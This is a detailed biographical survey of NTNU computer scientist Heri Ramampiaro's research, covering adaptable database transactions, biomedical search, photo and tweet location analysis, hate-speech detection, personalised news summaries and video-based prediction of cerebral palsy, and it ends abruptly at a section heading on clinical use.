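# Heri Ramampiaro: career and research of an NTNU computer scientist

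## Education, doctoral research and posts at NTNU

Heri Ramampiaro is a computer scientist at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim, where he is professor and head of the Department of Computer Science. His NTNU staff profile, *Heri Ramampiaro*, lists his main interests as information extraction, data and text mining, machine learning and information retrieval. Information retrieval means finding and ranking the documents, images or other items in a collection that best answer a query. Text mining means using computers to extract facts, patterns or categories from large amounts of text. Machine learning means building programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing out the rules they follow. Ramampiaro came to these subjects from databases, and his doctorate was about what a database should do when several people are working on the same unfinished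 piece of work.

The department is known by its Norwegian initials, IDI. Ramampiaro belongs to its Data and Artificial Intelligence group (DART), which he once headed. According to NTNU's *Data and artificial intelligence*, the group works on storing and querying structured data, information retrieval, and logical, probabilistic and biologically inspired methods.

### Degrees and posts

Ramampiaro earned a Dr.ing., an older Norwegian doctorate in engineering, in 2001 with the thesis *CAGISTrans: Adaptable Transactional Support for Cooperative Work*, number 2001:94 in NTNU's series. No other step in his academic career up to the professorship has a public date. Neither his staff profile nor his short homepage at NTNU lists an earlier degree or the year he became associate professor or professor. NTNU lists several of his papers from 2000 to 2004 under the name Herindrasana Ramampiaro, but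 searching for that name does not turn up the missing degree or dates.

| Date | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| No public record | Degree before the doctorate |
| 2001 | Dr.ing., NTNU |
| No public date | Associate professor |
| No public date | Professor at IDI |
| No public date | Head of DART (a past post) |
| 2021–2022 | Leader of the government's expert group on sharing industrial data |
| By August 2022 | Head of IDI |
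| 2022–2025 | Director of the Norwegian Open AI-Lab |

Ramampiaro was head of IDI by August 2022 at the latest, when the department's staff answered a survey for Deloitte, the consultancy he had brought in as head. His papers from 2002 and 2004 list the same department as his address, so he seems to have stayed on just after his doctorate, though his position is unclear.

### Why ordinary transactions get in the way

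CAGISTrans is a framework for adapting transactions to cooperative work. Ramampiaro published on it mostly with Mads Nygård, now professor emeritus in DART. According to the publication list on Ramampiaro's NTNU page, the two reviewed other people's transaction models in 1999 and presented their own framework at two conferences in 2001. The details below come from the long journal version, *CAGISTrans* (Ramampiaro and Nygård, 2004).

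A transaction is a group of database operations that the system treats as one unit. Moving money between two bank accounts is the usual illustration, since it takes one operation to subtract the sum and another to add it. Database systems traditionally guarantee four properties for such a unit, known together as ACID:

- Atomicity: either all the operations take effect or none does.
- Consistency: the transaction leads from one correct state of the data to another.
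- Isolation: the transaction runs as if no other were running, and nobody sees its intermediate results.
- Durability: once the transaction has finished, its result survives a crash.

These guarantees don't inconvenience the user during a bank transfer that takes a fraction of a second. But if two engineers spend six weeks designing a program and the database treats that work as one transaction, atomicity means that a failure in week five erases everything since week one. Isolation is arguably worse, because neither engineer can see the other's draft until it is finished, and working together consists mostly of looking at each other's drafts. Ramampiaro and Nygård attribute these problems to an assumption in traditional systems that users only compete for data.

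Isolation cannot simply be switched off, though, because one purpose of it is to prevent cascades. If Tom builds on John's draft and John then throws the draft away, Tom's work loses its basis, and so does any work built on Tom's. A system that lets people share unfinished results therefore needs a precise rule about who has to stop when somebody else fails.

Ramampiaro and Nygård make atomicity and isolation adjustable and leave consistency and durability unchanged, which gives four combinations. An ordinary transaction has full atomicity and full isolation. Relaxed atomicity with full isolation allows part of a job to fail by itself but still prevents cooperation, as in the nested transactions that J. E. B. Moss proposed in the early 1980s. Full atomicity with relaxed isolation lets people share, but one failure rolls back everyone's work, so Ramampiaro and Nygård would keep it for small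 joint tasks in which nobody has invested much. Most of their article concerns the fourth combination, in which both properties are relaxed.

### What users settle beforehand

Other researchers had already built frameworks for designing custom transaction models. In ASSET, the designer programs the model and compiles it before any transaction runs. TSME checks a specification in advance and then allows no change to it until the transactions have ended or somebody interrupts them. Both require people to know at the outset who will do what and share what with whom, but people on a long design project usually don't know this.

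CAGISTrans splits the description of a transaction model into a characteristics specification and an execution specification. Users fix the characteristics specification before work begins. In it, they choose full or relaxed atomicity and isolation, the dependencies between transactions, the criterion the system will use to judge whether an execution is correct, and the policies that go with that criterion, such as the kinds of lock. The execution specification contains the operations that transactions may carry out and the rules that constrain them, and much of this can change while the work is running.

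The rule about who has to stop belongs to the fixed part. In Moss's scheme it follows the family tree: when a parent transaction aborts, all its children abort too, while a child's failure leaves the parent untouched. Ramampiaro and Nygård object with the case of a cancelled software project. The project is the parent and has failed, but some of its activities are complete and might be useful in a later project, so why discard them? They also want to be able to say that the failure of some particular child does bring down its parent. So they separate aborting from parentage. For a transaction *T* with constituent transactions *t*₀, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ, they define

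AbortSet(*t*ᵢ) = { *t*ⱼ ∈ *T* | abort(*t*ᵢ) → abort(*t*ⱼ), *i* ≠ *j* },

which is the set of transactions that have to abort if *t*ᵢ does. Users decide what goes into each set. When *t*ᵢ fails, the system runs a procedure called DoAbort(*t*ᵢ), which marks *t*ᵢ as aborted and then calls DoAbort on every member of AbortSet(*t*ᵢ) that it has not already marked.

In their example, transaction T1 has two children, T1.1 and T1.2, and T1.2 has a child, T1.2.1. The users have chosen AbortSet(T1) = {T1.1} and AbortSet(T1.2) = {T1, T1.2.1}, and left the sets of T1.1 and T1.2.1 empty.

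Suppose T1.2 fails.

1. DoAbort(T1.2) marks T1.2 and looks up its set, which contains T1 and T1.2.1.
2. T1 has no mark yet, so DoAbort(T1) marks it and looks up its set, which contains T1.1.
3. DoAbort(T1.1) marks T1.1 and finds an empty set. The procedure goes back to the list from step 1.
4. DoAbort(T1.2.1) marks T1.2.1, finds an empty set, and nothing remains to do.

All four transactions have ended. T1.1 ended because T1 did; it is not in the set of T1.2. If T1.1 fails instead, the procedure marks it, finds an empty set and stops, and the other three transactions continue. The same happens if T1.2.1 fails.

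If T1 itself fails, T1.1 fails too, but T1.2 and T1.2.1 keep running, as the cancelled project required. This is the case that differs most from Moss's model. The procedure always terminates, even if users specify circular dependencies, because each call marks one more transaction and the procedure is never called twice on the same transaction.

With relaxed isolation, an abort set can include transactions from other families. In a second example, T1.2.1 has shared its results with T2.2, a child of another transaction, T2, so AbortSet(T1.2.1) now contains T2.2. If T1.2.1 fails, T2.2 has to abort, but its sibling T2.1 continues. If T1.2 fails instead, the procedure aborts T2.2 and the whole T1 family, while T2 and T2.1 survive. The cascade that isolation was meant to prevent still happens, but it affects only transactions that depended on the failed work, provided that somebody filled in the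 sets correctly.

### What may change while the work runs

For the changeable part, Ramampiaro and Nygård first tried other researchers' model, the cooperative transaction hierarchy, which uses a formal grammar to describe forbidden and required sequences of operations. They found that every change to the rules meant editing the grammar, regenerating the programs that processed it and restarting the transactions. The grammar's complexity also grew in proportion to the number of transactions and operations. They abandoned this method and devised three simpler kinds of rule.

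*Conflicts* list pairs of operations that may not run at the same time. *Permits* are exceptions to conflicts for named transactions. *Demands* specify operations that must happen in a certain order.

Whether two operations conflict depends on what each one reads and writes, and on why it reads. Ramampiaro and Nygård distinguish browsing, where a different value would not change what the reader does next, from incorporating, where it might. Every operation has a set of objects that it reads (InSet), a set that it writes (OutSet) and a set that it merely browses (BrowseSet, a part of InSet). Two operations are compatible when

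OutSetᵢ ∩ OutSetⱼ = ∅,
every object in InSetᵢ ∩ OutSetⱼ is in BrowseSetᵢ, and
every object in InSetⱼ ∩ OutSetᵢ is in BrowseSetⱼ.

The two never write the same object, and if one reads something the other is changing, it is only browsing. Without the distinction between browsing and other reads, any overlap between what one reads and what the other writes would count as a conflict.

In their running example, two engineers, Tom and John, are writing a graphical user interface and a processing module that feeds it. Each module has an interface description and a body of code. To edit the user interface's code, Tom browses that module's interface description and incorporates the description of John's module. Because Tom is only browsing the user interface's description, somebody else may edit it while he works. John may not edit his own module's description, because Tom is relying on it, and the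 conflict rule requires one of them to wait.

If John and Tom find the wait unacceptable, they can add a permit that lets only the two of them carry out these operations at the same time. Under the permit, Tom's transaction may not commit (finish and make its results permanent) before John's does, and if John's aborts, so does Tom's. John may then change his interface description again after Tom has built on the old version. The permit allows this, but it leaves Tom's code out of date. So they also need a demand that Tom edit his code again whenever John edits the description. Ramampiaro and Nygård use this sequence to argue that all three kinds of rule are necessary, and for this case the argument works. With conflicts alone, the engineers cannot work at the same time, and once a permit lets them, only the demand stops them from finishing with mismatched modules.

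Some of these rules are easier to change midway than others. Adding a permit is always safe, since it affects only later operations. Withdrawing one may turn something Tom has already done into a violation, and the system then searches its log and asks the user whether to abort the operation, ignore the problem or keep the permit. Dropping a demand does no harm, but adding one may require an operation between two that have already run, so that the later one has to run again. The list of conflicts is fixed once work has begun, because the authors expected that changing it would be unmanageably complex. Users can add permits for more freedom or take out locks for less.

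The locks are also looser than usual. A "collaborative lock" lets a second person lock an object that somebody already holds, after declaring what they intend to do with it. The system allows browsing at once, but incorporating the object requires a demand that specifies what must happen afterwards. If both people want to modify the object, the system warns them and they have to negotiate. Engineers also have private, group and public workspaces, so John can release a half-finished description to Tom's group and keep it from the rest of the company.

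### How far the system got, and its limits

Ramampiaro and Nygård built prototypes in Java, with the specifications written in XML, a text format for structured data. The software runs on top of existing databases, file systems and web servers. They reported that the component that handles rule changes was 80 per cent complete and the one that executes transactions 75 per cent. Users could add permits and demands while transactions ran, so the central idea was working in software. The conflict rule that takes browsing into account existed only as a design. The prototype detected plain read and write conflicts, and could not have distinguished between Tom's two kinds of reading.

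The two authors acknowledge several drawbacks. Someone has to write the transaction model in XML, which may take more expertise than the average user has, and there was not yet a finished graphical interface. Checking every operation against the rules adds overhead. The work did not cover full recovery after a crash. An underlying database can keep its own log for this, but where the shared material is in ordinary files or on a web server, CAGISTrans would have to do the recovery itself, and it had only a simple log for handling aborts. Recovery, replication and full support for devices that often lose their connection were still open problems when Ramampiaro (2007) proposed extending CAGISTrans to mobile work in *Supporting Collborative Mobile Applications using Adaptable Transactional Framework*.

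They respond to the concern about overhead by arguing that throughput, the number of transactions completed in a given time, matters less in cooperative work because transactions last so long. Throughput is the traditional measure of a transaction system, but they argue that users in cooperative work notice response time, the wait after each request. That seems right, but the checks run while somebody is waiting for an answer, so they add to response time too. The article reports no measurements of throughput or response time, and it doesn't describe a trial with working engineers. The case for CAGISTrans rests on worked examples and a prototype that ran. These show that the rules can be changed in mid-project, but they don't show whether a design team would put up with writing them.

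Ramampiaro extended his interest in cooperation to mobile workers in MOWAHS (Mobile Work Across Heterogeneous Systems), where he worked with Nygård, Alf Inge Wang, Carl-Fredrik Sørensen, Hien Nam Le and Reidar Conradi. The project began in January 2001 with funding from the Research Council of Norway. In *The MOWAHS Characterisation Framework for Mobile Work*, Sørensen, Wang and colleagues analysed the tasks in a mobile job to find out what software it requires. They scored each task, mostly from 1 to 5, on attributes such as dependence on a place, time limits and cooperation with other tasks. Their test case, a researcher attending a conference, averaged 2.50, which indicates low to medium complexity.

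## Research on searching and mining text and images

Ramampiaro's research on search began in biology. NTNU lists him as a co-author of GeneTools, a 2005 set of resources for describing what genes do, and of a 2007 prototype for finding abstracts about protein interactions. By 2009 he had his own search tool, BioTracer. He later worked with photographs, tweets and news articles, mostly in work that other people led.

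### BioTracer, 2009 to 2011

Biomedical terms are difficult for search engines to handle. "SOS" can be a call for help or a gene, short for "Son of sevenless". "NOT" can be a protein, but search engines usually discard the word "not" because it is so common. Authors also spell the same name in several ways. In *Supporting BioMedical Information Retrieval* (2011), Ramampiaro and Chen Li, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, tried to address these problems without a controlled vocabulary. Their system, BioTracer, changes how documents are ranked and lets users influence the ranking. Ramampiaro is the paper's first author and the sole author of earlier BioTracer papers from 2009 and 2010, so BioTracer is more clearly his own work than anything else in this section.

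BioTracer takes a query and searches the titles and abstracts in MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical publications. It starts from BM25, a standard formula that gives a document points for each query word it contains. A word earns more points if few other documents contain it and if it occurs often in this one, with a correction for the document's length. Ramampiaro and Li made five additions:

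1. A word in the title counts twice as much as a word in the abstract.
2. Users can end a word with an asterisk, so that "ferroportin\*" also finds "ferroportin1" and "ferroportin-1". The usual alternative, cutting every word down to its stem, brought no significant benefit in their tests. It can also confuse the proteins that activate a given protein with those that it activates.
3. Users can filter the results with AND, OR and NOT.
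4. The system multiplies each document's score by a factor that depends on how many of the query words it contains.
5. Users can mark results as relevant, and the system then recalculates the weights of the query words and ranks the results again.

The factor in step 4, for a query *q* and a document *d*, is

Γ(*q*, *d*) = (query words found in *d* / most query words found in any retrieved document)⁴.

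If the best match contains four query words and another document contains three, the second document keeps (3/4)⁴ of its score, or about 32 per cent. A document with two keeps about 6 per cent. Ramampiaro and Li chose the fourth power by experiment.

They tested the system on 50 topics from the 2004 Genomics Track of TREC, a series of search engine evaluations in which human judges decide which documents are relevant. Their main measure was mean average precision. It is calculated by taking the share of relevant documents among the results up to and including each relevant one, then averaging these shares for each query and across all queries. A perfect ranking scores 1. Plain BM25 scored 0.398, the extended version 0.512 and the version with user feedback 0.513. Feedback made more difference at the top of the list, raising the share of relevant documents among the first ten from 67 to 71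 per cent.

The gain over plain BM25 is convincing, since both versions searched the same documents for the same topics. Ramampiaro and Li also report beating the best TREC entry of 2004, which scored 0.4075, "assuming similar experiments". The experiments differed, however, because BioTracer searched only the 42,255 documents that the judges had assessed, out of about 4.6 million in the TREC collection. That left far fewer irrelevant documents that it could retrieve by mistake. The feedback was also simulated using the judges' relevance marks, and a real user would be less reliable.

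Ramampiaro and Li chose settings such as the double weight for titles by hand. In learning to rank, a program instead fits the ranking to examples of good and bad results. *Hybrid Learning-to-Rank Approach for Complex Information Retrieval Systems* (Bessai-Mechmache, Hanifi and Ait Idir, 2026) applies this method to biomedical question answering. In 2014, according to NTNU, Ramampiaro, Hai Thanh Nguyen and others used learning to rank in a fashion recommender that inferred customers' tastes from their behaviour. In 2013, Ramampiaro and Krisztian Balog compared ranking with classification as ways to find new documents for updating entries in a knowledge base, a structured store of facts.

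### Pictures of the same event, 2010 to 2015

Massimiliano Ruocco and Ramampiaro worked on finding photographs of the same event on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Two people at a concert may tag their pictures with different words, and a tag such as "music" fits thousands of other occasions. The researchers could also use the time and coordinates attached to a picture. About 220 million Flickr pictures had coordinates then. NTNU lists seven of their papers on this subject, all with Ruocco as first author.

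The first, from 2010, grouped pictures with a suffix tree, an index that makes it quick to find sequences that several texts share. Later they used Ripley's K-function, a tool from spatial statistics that measures whether points bunch together. For *n* points in a region of area *A*, and a chosen distance *r*,

K = *A* × (number of ordered pairs of points less than *r* apart) / *n*².

To apply the K-function to a tag, one counts the pairs of pictures with that tag whose locations are close together. A high value means that the tag is concentrated in particular places. A variant called the cross-K-function counts nearby pairs with one picture from each of two tags, so it can show that the tags occur in the same places even if no photographer used both. From 2013 the two researchers combined these spatial patterns with patterns in time, which helps separate events at the same place, such as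 two concerts in one park on different weekends.

### Where a tweet was written, 2018 and 2019

Ramampiaro returned to the K-function in work on tweets with Özer Özdikis (printed as "Ozer Ozdikis" in the papers) and Kjetil Nørvåg at NTNU. Only 1 to 3 per cent of tweets carry coordinates, so they wanted to use a tweet's text alone to estimate where in a city it was written. The work led to three papers, all with Özdikis as first author and Ramampiaro as second.

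Even a place name can mislead. In London, tweets with "heathrow terminal" bunch more tightly around the airport than tweets with "heathrow" alone. Tweets with "heathrow express" are scattered, probably because people write about the train from all over the city. Ozdikis, Ramampiaro and Nørvåg, in *Spatial Statistics of Term Co-occurrences for Location Prediction of Tweets* (2018), devised a test to find such pairs of neighbouring words:

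1. Collect the training tweets that contain a word, such as "heathrow", and count how many of them contain the pair, such as "heathrow express". Call that number *n*.
2. Calculate K for the tweets with the pair, using a distance of 500 metres.
3. Draw *n* tweets at random from all those with "heathrow", calculate K for them, and repeat this 500 times.
4. Keep the pair if its K lies above or below the range of the random samples, at the 5 per cent level.

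The researchers divided London into 10,000 cells and gave the 10,095 selected pairs, along with single words, to a naive Bayes classifier, which finds the most probable cell by multiplying the probabilities of the words. On 24,473 test tweets, the median distance between the estimated and true locations fell from 1.08 kilometres with the best selection of single words to 0.74 kilometres with the pairs added. The share of tweets assigned to the correct cell rose from 40.7 to 43.5 per cent. When the researchers instead used all 99,452 pairs that occurred in at least five tweets, the share fell to 38.7 per cent, lower than with single words alone.

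Naive Bayes treats every cell separately. If ten people mention a pub from one cell, the cell across the street gets no credit for being close. In *Locality-adapted Kernel Densities for Tweet Localization*, also from 2018, the same authors replaced it with kernel density estimation, which turns a set of points into a smooth map of probability. It places a small hill over every point and adds up the hills. For points *l*₁, …, *l*ₙ on a line, the density at a place *l* is

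f(*l*) = (1/*nh*) Σ K((*l* − *l*ᵢ)/*h*), with K(*x*) = e^(−*x*²/2) / √(2π).

Here, K is the shape of the hill and is unrelated to Ripley's function. The bandwidth *h* sets the width of each hill.

Here is an invented example. Along a straight road, people have written three tweets containing the word "harbour", at kilometres 1, 2 and 6. The density per kilometre is then:

| Place on the road | *h* = 1 km | *h* = 0.5 km |
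|---|---|---|
| Kilometre 1.5 | 0.235 | 0.323 |
| Kilometre 4 | 0.037 | 0.0002 |
| Kilometre 6 | 0.133 | 0.266 |

With the wide hills, a new "harbour" tweet could plausibly come from kilometre 4, where nobody has used the word before, but with the narrow ones this is almost impossible. A narrow bandwidth suits a street name, and a wide one suits a word like "the", which people use everywhere.

Ozdikis and colleagues gave each word its own bandwidth, based on how much the word reveals about location. They measured this with the word's information gain ratio (IGR), which is the reduction in uncertainty about a tweet's cell from knowing whether the tweet contains the word, divided by the uncertainty about whether it does. The ratio runs from about 0.05 for the least local word to 1 for the most local. They multiplied a standard bandwidth by (1 − IGR + λ), where λ is the lowest ratio in the data.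 "Heathrow" has a ratio of 0.711, so its bandwidth is about a third of the standard one. To place a new tweet, the program adds up the probability maps of its words, weighting each map by the word's ratio, and picks the cell with the highest total.

In the third paper, *Locality-Adapted Kernel Densities of Term Co-occurrences for Location Prediction of Tweets* (2019), Ozdikis, Ramampiaro and Nørvåg combined the two ideas by building maps for selected word pairs as well as single words. They used about 307,000 tweets from London, 154,000 from Paris and 38,000 from Berlin, training on 95 per cent and testing on the rest. The strongest competing method was a neural network, a program made of layers of simple calculating units whose settings it learns from examples. Its design came from a system with the lowest median error in a 2016 contest.

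| City | Median error, network | Median error, new method | Exact cell, network | Exact cell, new method | Within 1 km, network | Within 1 km, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.887 km | 0.693 km | 42.4% | 42.2% | 51.2% | 55.5% |
| Paris | 0.588 km | 0.528 km | 48.3% | 45.5% | 52.5% | 56.6% |
| Berlin | 1.067 km | 0.766 km | 45.6% | 41.8% | 49.6% | 52.6% |

The network found the exact cell slightly more often, but its errors tended to be larger. Ozdikis and colleagues attribute this to the new method's hills, which give some probability to neighbouring cells. For most uses, smaller errors probably matter more than a few extra exact matches, so the new method seems better. But it needs to know the city in advance. Every test tweet came from inside the grid, and locating a tweet within London is easier than locating it anywhere in the world.

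### Hate speech on Twitter, 2018

In *Effective hate-speech detection in Twitter data using recurrent neural networks* (2018), Georgios Pitsilis, Ramampiaro and Helge Langseth classified tweets as neutral, racist or sexist. Telenor, the Norwegian telecommunications company, funded the research through its joint laboratory with NTNU. Langseth also worked with Ramampiaro on power markets.

The network receives a tweet as a list of 30 numbers, which are the frequency ranks of its words, with zeros added if the tweet is shorter. Many other detectors started from ready-made tables of word meanings, which don't contain the invented spellings and joined words that people use in abusive posts. Ranking by frequency also works in any language, at least in principle.

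Besides a tweet's words, the network can receive up to three numbers giving the shares of the author's labelled tweets that are neutral, racist and sexist. A user with eight neutral tweets and two sexist ones would have the values 0.8, 0 and 0.2. Pitsilis and colleagues tried this because a user's tendency to post racist or sexist tweets correlated strongly with the tweet's label, at 0.71 for racism and 0.76 for sexism.

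The classification then works like this:

1. A recurrent layer processes the input in order and keeps a memory of what came earlier. It is of a type known as long short-term memory (LSTM).
2. Two further layers turn its output into a probability for each of the three classes.
3. Three or five such networks, with different combinations of the author's numbers, classify the same tweet.
4. The majority wins. If all of them disagree, the most confident network decides.

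The researchers used 15,998 labelled tweets published by Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy. They divided the tweets into ten parts and tested the system on each part after training it on the other nine. They scored each class by precision (*P*, the share of tweets put in the class that belong there), recall (*R*, the share of tweets belonging to the class that the system finds) and the F-score, which combines the two as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The overall score is the average of the three F-scores, weighted by class size.

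One network with the words alone scored 0.9196. Adding all three numbers about the author raised this to 0.9265, and the group of five networks reached 0.9320. The best earlier result, by Pinkesh Badjatiya and others, was 0.9300. That lead is very small, and it comes from a comparison with a published figure, on a corpus from which some tweets had since disappeared. The scores for the separate classes in the group of five are more revealing:

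| Class | Tweets | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10,889 | 0.9406 | 0.9631 | 0.9517 |
| Racism | 1,943 | 0.7623 | 0.6617 | 0.7084 |
| Sexism | 3,166 | 0.9992 | 0.9980 | 0.9986 |

The system missed a third of the racist tweets, classing nearly all of them as neutral. This barely affects the overall score, because only 12 per cent of the tweets are racist.

Pitsilis and colleagues calculate the numbers describing a tweet's author from that person's labelled tweets, but they don't say whether they left out the tweets they were testing on. If they didn't, the network received a hint about the answer. The numbers also can't help with somebody's first tweet, and the system did best on the users who posted the most abuse. The researchers expect that people would change their behaviour once they saw how the system classed their tweets. They used only one data set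 and left other languages for later. *Improved two-stage hate speech classification for twitter* (2022) reports tests of its classifier on a public corpus of 16,000 tweets and then on a different data set.

### PersonalSum, 2024

By 2024, large language models, neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, could summarise a news article about as well as a journalist. In *PersonalSum*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked whether such a summary contains what a particular reader cares about. Ramampiaro is listed after Jon Atle Gulla as the last of six authors, a position that often goes to a senior adviser. Peng Liu was the contact for the paper. NTNU's lists contain no paper by Ramampiaro from 2025 or 2026.

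The group collected the data in Norwegian, in three stages. First, GPT-4 summarised 465 articles from the media company Schibsted, and three students corrected the summaries and marked the sentences each one was based on. Next, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, received six dollars per job, which covered three articles. They summarised each article according to their own interests, marked their source sentences and answered questions to show that they had read it. Finally, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored how well each summary matched its marked sentences, and people checked the summaries with low scores and a tenth of those with high scores. Only 668 of the first 1,395 summaries passed. After further rounds, the group had 1,099 personal summaries of 441 articles, written by 39 workers.

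The machine's summaries drew heavily on the first fifth of an article, while the workers' summaries drew fairly evenly on all parts of it. Different readers chose different parts in 353 of the 389 articles that had more than one personal summary.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether models could imitate a given reader. They gave each model some of the reader's earlier summaries, and sometimes also the names, story elements or parts of the article that the reader had favoured. They compared the output with what the reader had written, mainly using ROUGE-1, which scores the overlap in single words from 0 to 100. Because the articles in a job often had nothing in common, the researchers also collected a second set of 276 summaries, in which the articles in each job shared at least three names.

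| Model | Main set, no reader history | Main set, best version | Related articles, no reader history | Related articles, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37.90 | 38.43 | 37.61 | 40.22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 35.21 | 35.91 | 35.87 | 38.04 |
| NorwAI-Mixtral-8x7B | 33.88 | 34.29 | 33.40 | 35.75 |

On the main set the gains were tiny, and two of the versions made GPT-3.5 Turbo worse. On related articles every version helped every model, by up to 2.6 points. Using ten earlier summaries gave worse results than using two. In one case GPT-3.5 Turbo mentioned Lillehammer in a summary after the town had appeared in the reader's history, although the reader's own summary left it out. When three students rated 50 samples for agreement with the reader's own summary, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4.03 without the history and 4.05 with all the information about the reader. Newer models have since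 replaced all three models tested, so these figures describe what was possible in 2024.

Even the larger gains may not come from knowing the reader's interests. A model given earlier summaries also learns how long they are and how people on this job write, and either could raise the overlap in words. Giving the model somebody else's summaries would have separated the two explanations, but the study compared it only with a model given no examples. The workers also couldn't choose their articles, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that workers bored by an article read only its beginning or end.

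## Research on machine learning for medicine, power markets and large data sets

While working on hate speech and the location of tweets, Ramampiaro also joined three groups that used other kinds of data. They predicted cerebral palsy from videos of infants, forecast imbalances in the Norwegian power grid, and searched for unusually dense parts of large networks and tables. Daniel Groos, Tárik Salem and Quang-Huy Duong are listed first on the main papers.

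### From a video to a risk of cerebral palsy

Cerebral palsy is a group of movement and posture disorders caused by injury to the developing brain. It affects about 2.1 in 1,000 people in high-income countries and up to 10 per cent of the infants at highest risk, according to *Machine Learning of Infant Spontaneous Movements for the Early Prediction of Cerebral Palsy*, a 2019 study by Espen Ihlen and others. Doctors usually diagnose it at 12 to 24 months. Predicting it earlier would let treatment start while the brain is most adaptable.

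Trained observers can give such a warning from a video. At about three months, infants lying on their backs normally make small, varied movements with the whole body, which clinicians call fidgety movements. If these are missing, the risk of cerebral palsy is much higher. Lars Adde, a physiotherapist at St Olavs Hospital in Trondheim, helped to introduce this General Movement Assessment there in the early 2000s. But the training is expensive and observers have to keep practising, so Adde doesn't think every hospital that needs a team can sustain one (*When a baby's small movements have big consequences*, Norwegian SciTech News, 2026).

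Adde, Groos, Ihlen, Ramampiaro and others therefore tried to automate the assessment. Their program works in four steps:

1. A neural network locates 19 points on the infant's body in every frame, including the nose, wrists and ankles.
2. The program joins the points into a moving stick figure and cuts the recording into five-second windows.
3. Further networks look for telling features of the movements in each window and turn them into a risk between 0 and 100 per cent.
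4. The median risk across all the windows becomes the infant's score. If it is above a fixed threshold, the program predicts cerebral palsy.

### Locating the body

The first step builds on EfficientPose, a family of networks that Groos, Ramampiaro and Ihlen (2020), in *EfficientPose*, developed from a popular open-source network, OpenPose. OpenPose takes in an image of 368 by 368 pixels but marks body points on a grid of only 46 by 46, so it cannot place a wrist very precisely. It also needs about 160 billion arithmetic operations per image. The three researchers made these changes:

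- A lighter type of network, EfficientNet, extracts the visual features.
- In all but the smallest version, the network examines the image at two sizes, using the larger for overall structure and the smaller for local detail.
- It makes three detection passes instead of six, with cheaper calculations in each. The first estimates the skeleton and the other two locate the points.
- It enlarges the final grid eightfold, which allows finer placement.

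They compared the networks on about 3,000 photographs from MPII, a collection showing people in everyday activities. The score is the percentage of body points that a network places close enough to their true positions, with the allowed error proportional to head size. If a box around someone's head measures 25 centimetres diagonally, the lenient score allows an error of 7.5 centimetres and the strict score allows 1.5 centimetres.

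| Network | Parameters | Operations per image | Lenient score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPose | 25.9 million | 160.4 billion | 87.6% | 22.8% |
| EfficientPose RT (smallest) | 0.46 million | 0.9 billion | 82.9% | 23.6% |
| EfficientPose II | 1.7 million | 7.7 billion | 88.2% | 30.2% |
| EfficientPose IV (largest) | 6.6 million | 72.9 billion | 89.8% | 35.6% |

Version II is the fairest comparison with OpenPose because both use images of the same size. It was more accurate on both scores with about a twentieth of the computing. The smallest version needs little enough computing to run on a phone-sized device, but it did worse than OpenPose on the lenient score. Even the largest version missed the strict target for almost two-thirds of the points, and some bigger networks by other groups scored slightly higher on MPII's official test.

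MPII shows mainly healthy adults, and Groos and colleagues warned that tracking infants, whose proportions differ, might require further training. Adde's team marked the body points by hand in 20,000 video frames to train a tracker for infants.

### The 2022 study of 557 infants

*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Method to Predict Cerebral Palsy* (Groos, Adde and colleagues, 2022) tested the full process, from video to prediction. Ramampiaro was one of 22 authors on the study, published in *JAMA Network Open*. It covered 557 infants at high risk of brain injury around birth, from 13 hospitals in Norway, the United States, Belgium and India. Most of the videos were taken about 12 weeks after the infants' due dates. Doctors later diagnosed cerebral palsy in 84 of them, or 15 per cent.

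The new networks learned movement features from the position and speed of the body points and the lengths of the body segments, whereas people had chosen the features for the group's 2019 method. *Markerless human pose estimation for biomedical applications* (2023), a survey, classes them as graph neural networks, which pass information between connected points. The early layers respond to a single joint or limb and the later ones to the whole body. An automatic search chose ten network designs, and the researchers trained seven copies of each. The program uses the median of the 70 predictions as the risk in a window. If more than three-quarters of the networks agree, it marks its answer as certain.

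The researchers grouped the infants by original study, country and type of cerebral palsy. They randomly assigned three-quarters of each group, 418 infants in all, to developing the program and kept the other 139 for the test. They call this external validation, but the term usually refers to testing on patients from somewhere new. These 139 came from the same studies as the training infants, so the test can't show how the program would perform at a hospital it has no data from.

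Sensitivity is the share of infants with cerebral palsy whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of infants without it whom the test clears. The program had a sensitivity of 71.4 per cent and a specificity of 94.1 per cent. For two certified observers, who agreed on a joint verdict without knowing the infants' medical histories, the figures were 70.0 and 88.7 per cent. For every 100 high-risk infants like those in the test, this means roughly:

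| Outcome | Program | Trained observers | 2019 method, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral palsy, flagged | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| Cerebral palsy, missed | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No cerebral palsy, wrongly flagged | 5 | 10 | 23 |
| No cerebral palsy, cleared | 80 | 76 | 62 |

Groos and colleagues set the program's sensitivity in advance to match the observers', so the two missed similar numbers of cases by design. They could still compare false alarms, and the program raised about half as many as the observers. Its overall accuracy of 90.6 per cent, however, was not significantly better than the observers' 85.9 per cent (*p* = 0.11). The improvement on the 2019 method was much larger and very unlikely to be due to chance.

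Only 21 infants in the test had cerebral palsy, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 89 per cent. The observers may also have been easier to match than usual, since they saw each infant once and counted sporadic fidgety movements as normal, which is not what the standard courses teach. Their sensitivity was lower than some reviews report.

The program detected every child who later could not walk, but only 58 per cent of those who could walk, with or without aids. It detected 92 per cent of children with spasticity on both sides of the body and 43 per cent of those with spasticity on one side. It was therefore weakest on mild cases, which doctors also tend to diagnose late. The researchers did not establish which movements the networks rely on.

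All these figures are for high-risk infants. Only half of infants with cerebral palsy have obvious risk factors at birth (Passmore, Kwong and colleagues, 2024, *Automated identification of abnormal infant movements from smart phone videos*), so there is a case for screening everybody. But among 10,000 ordinary newborns, about 21 would have the condition. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the program would find 15 of them and wrongly flag about 590 others, frightening many parents for each child found.

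### Clinical use by 2026

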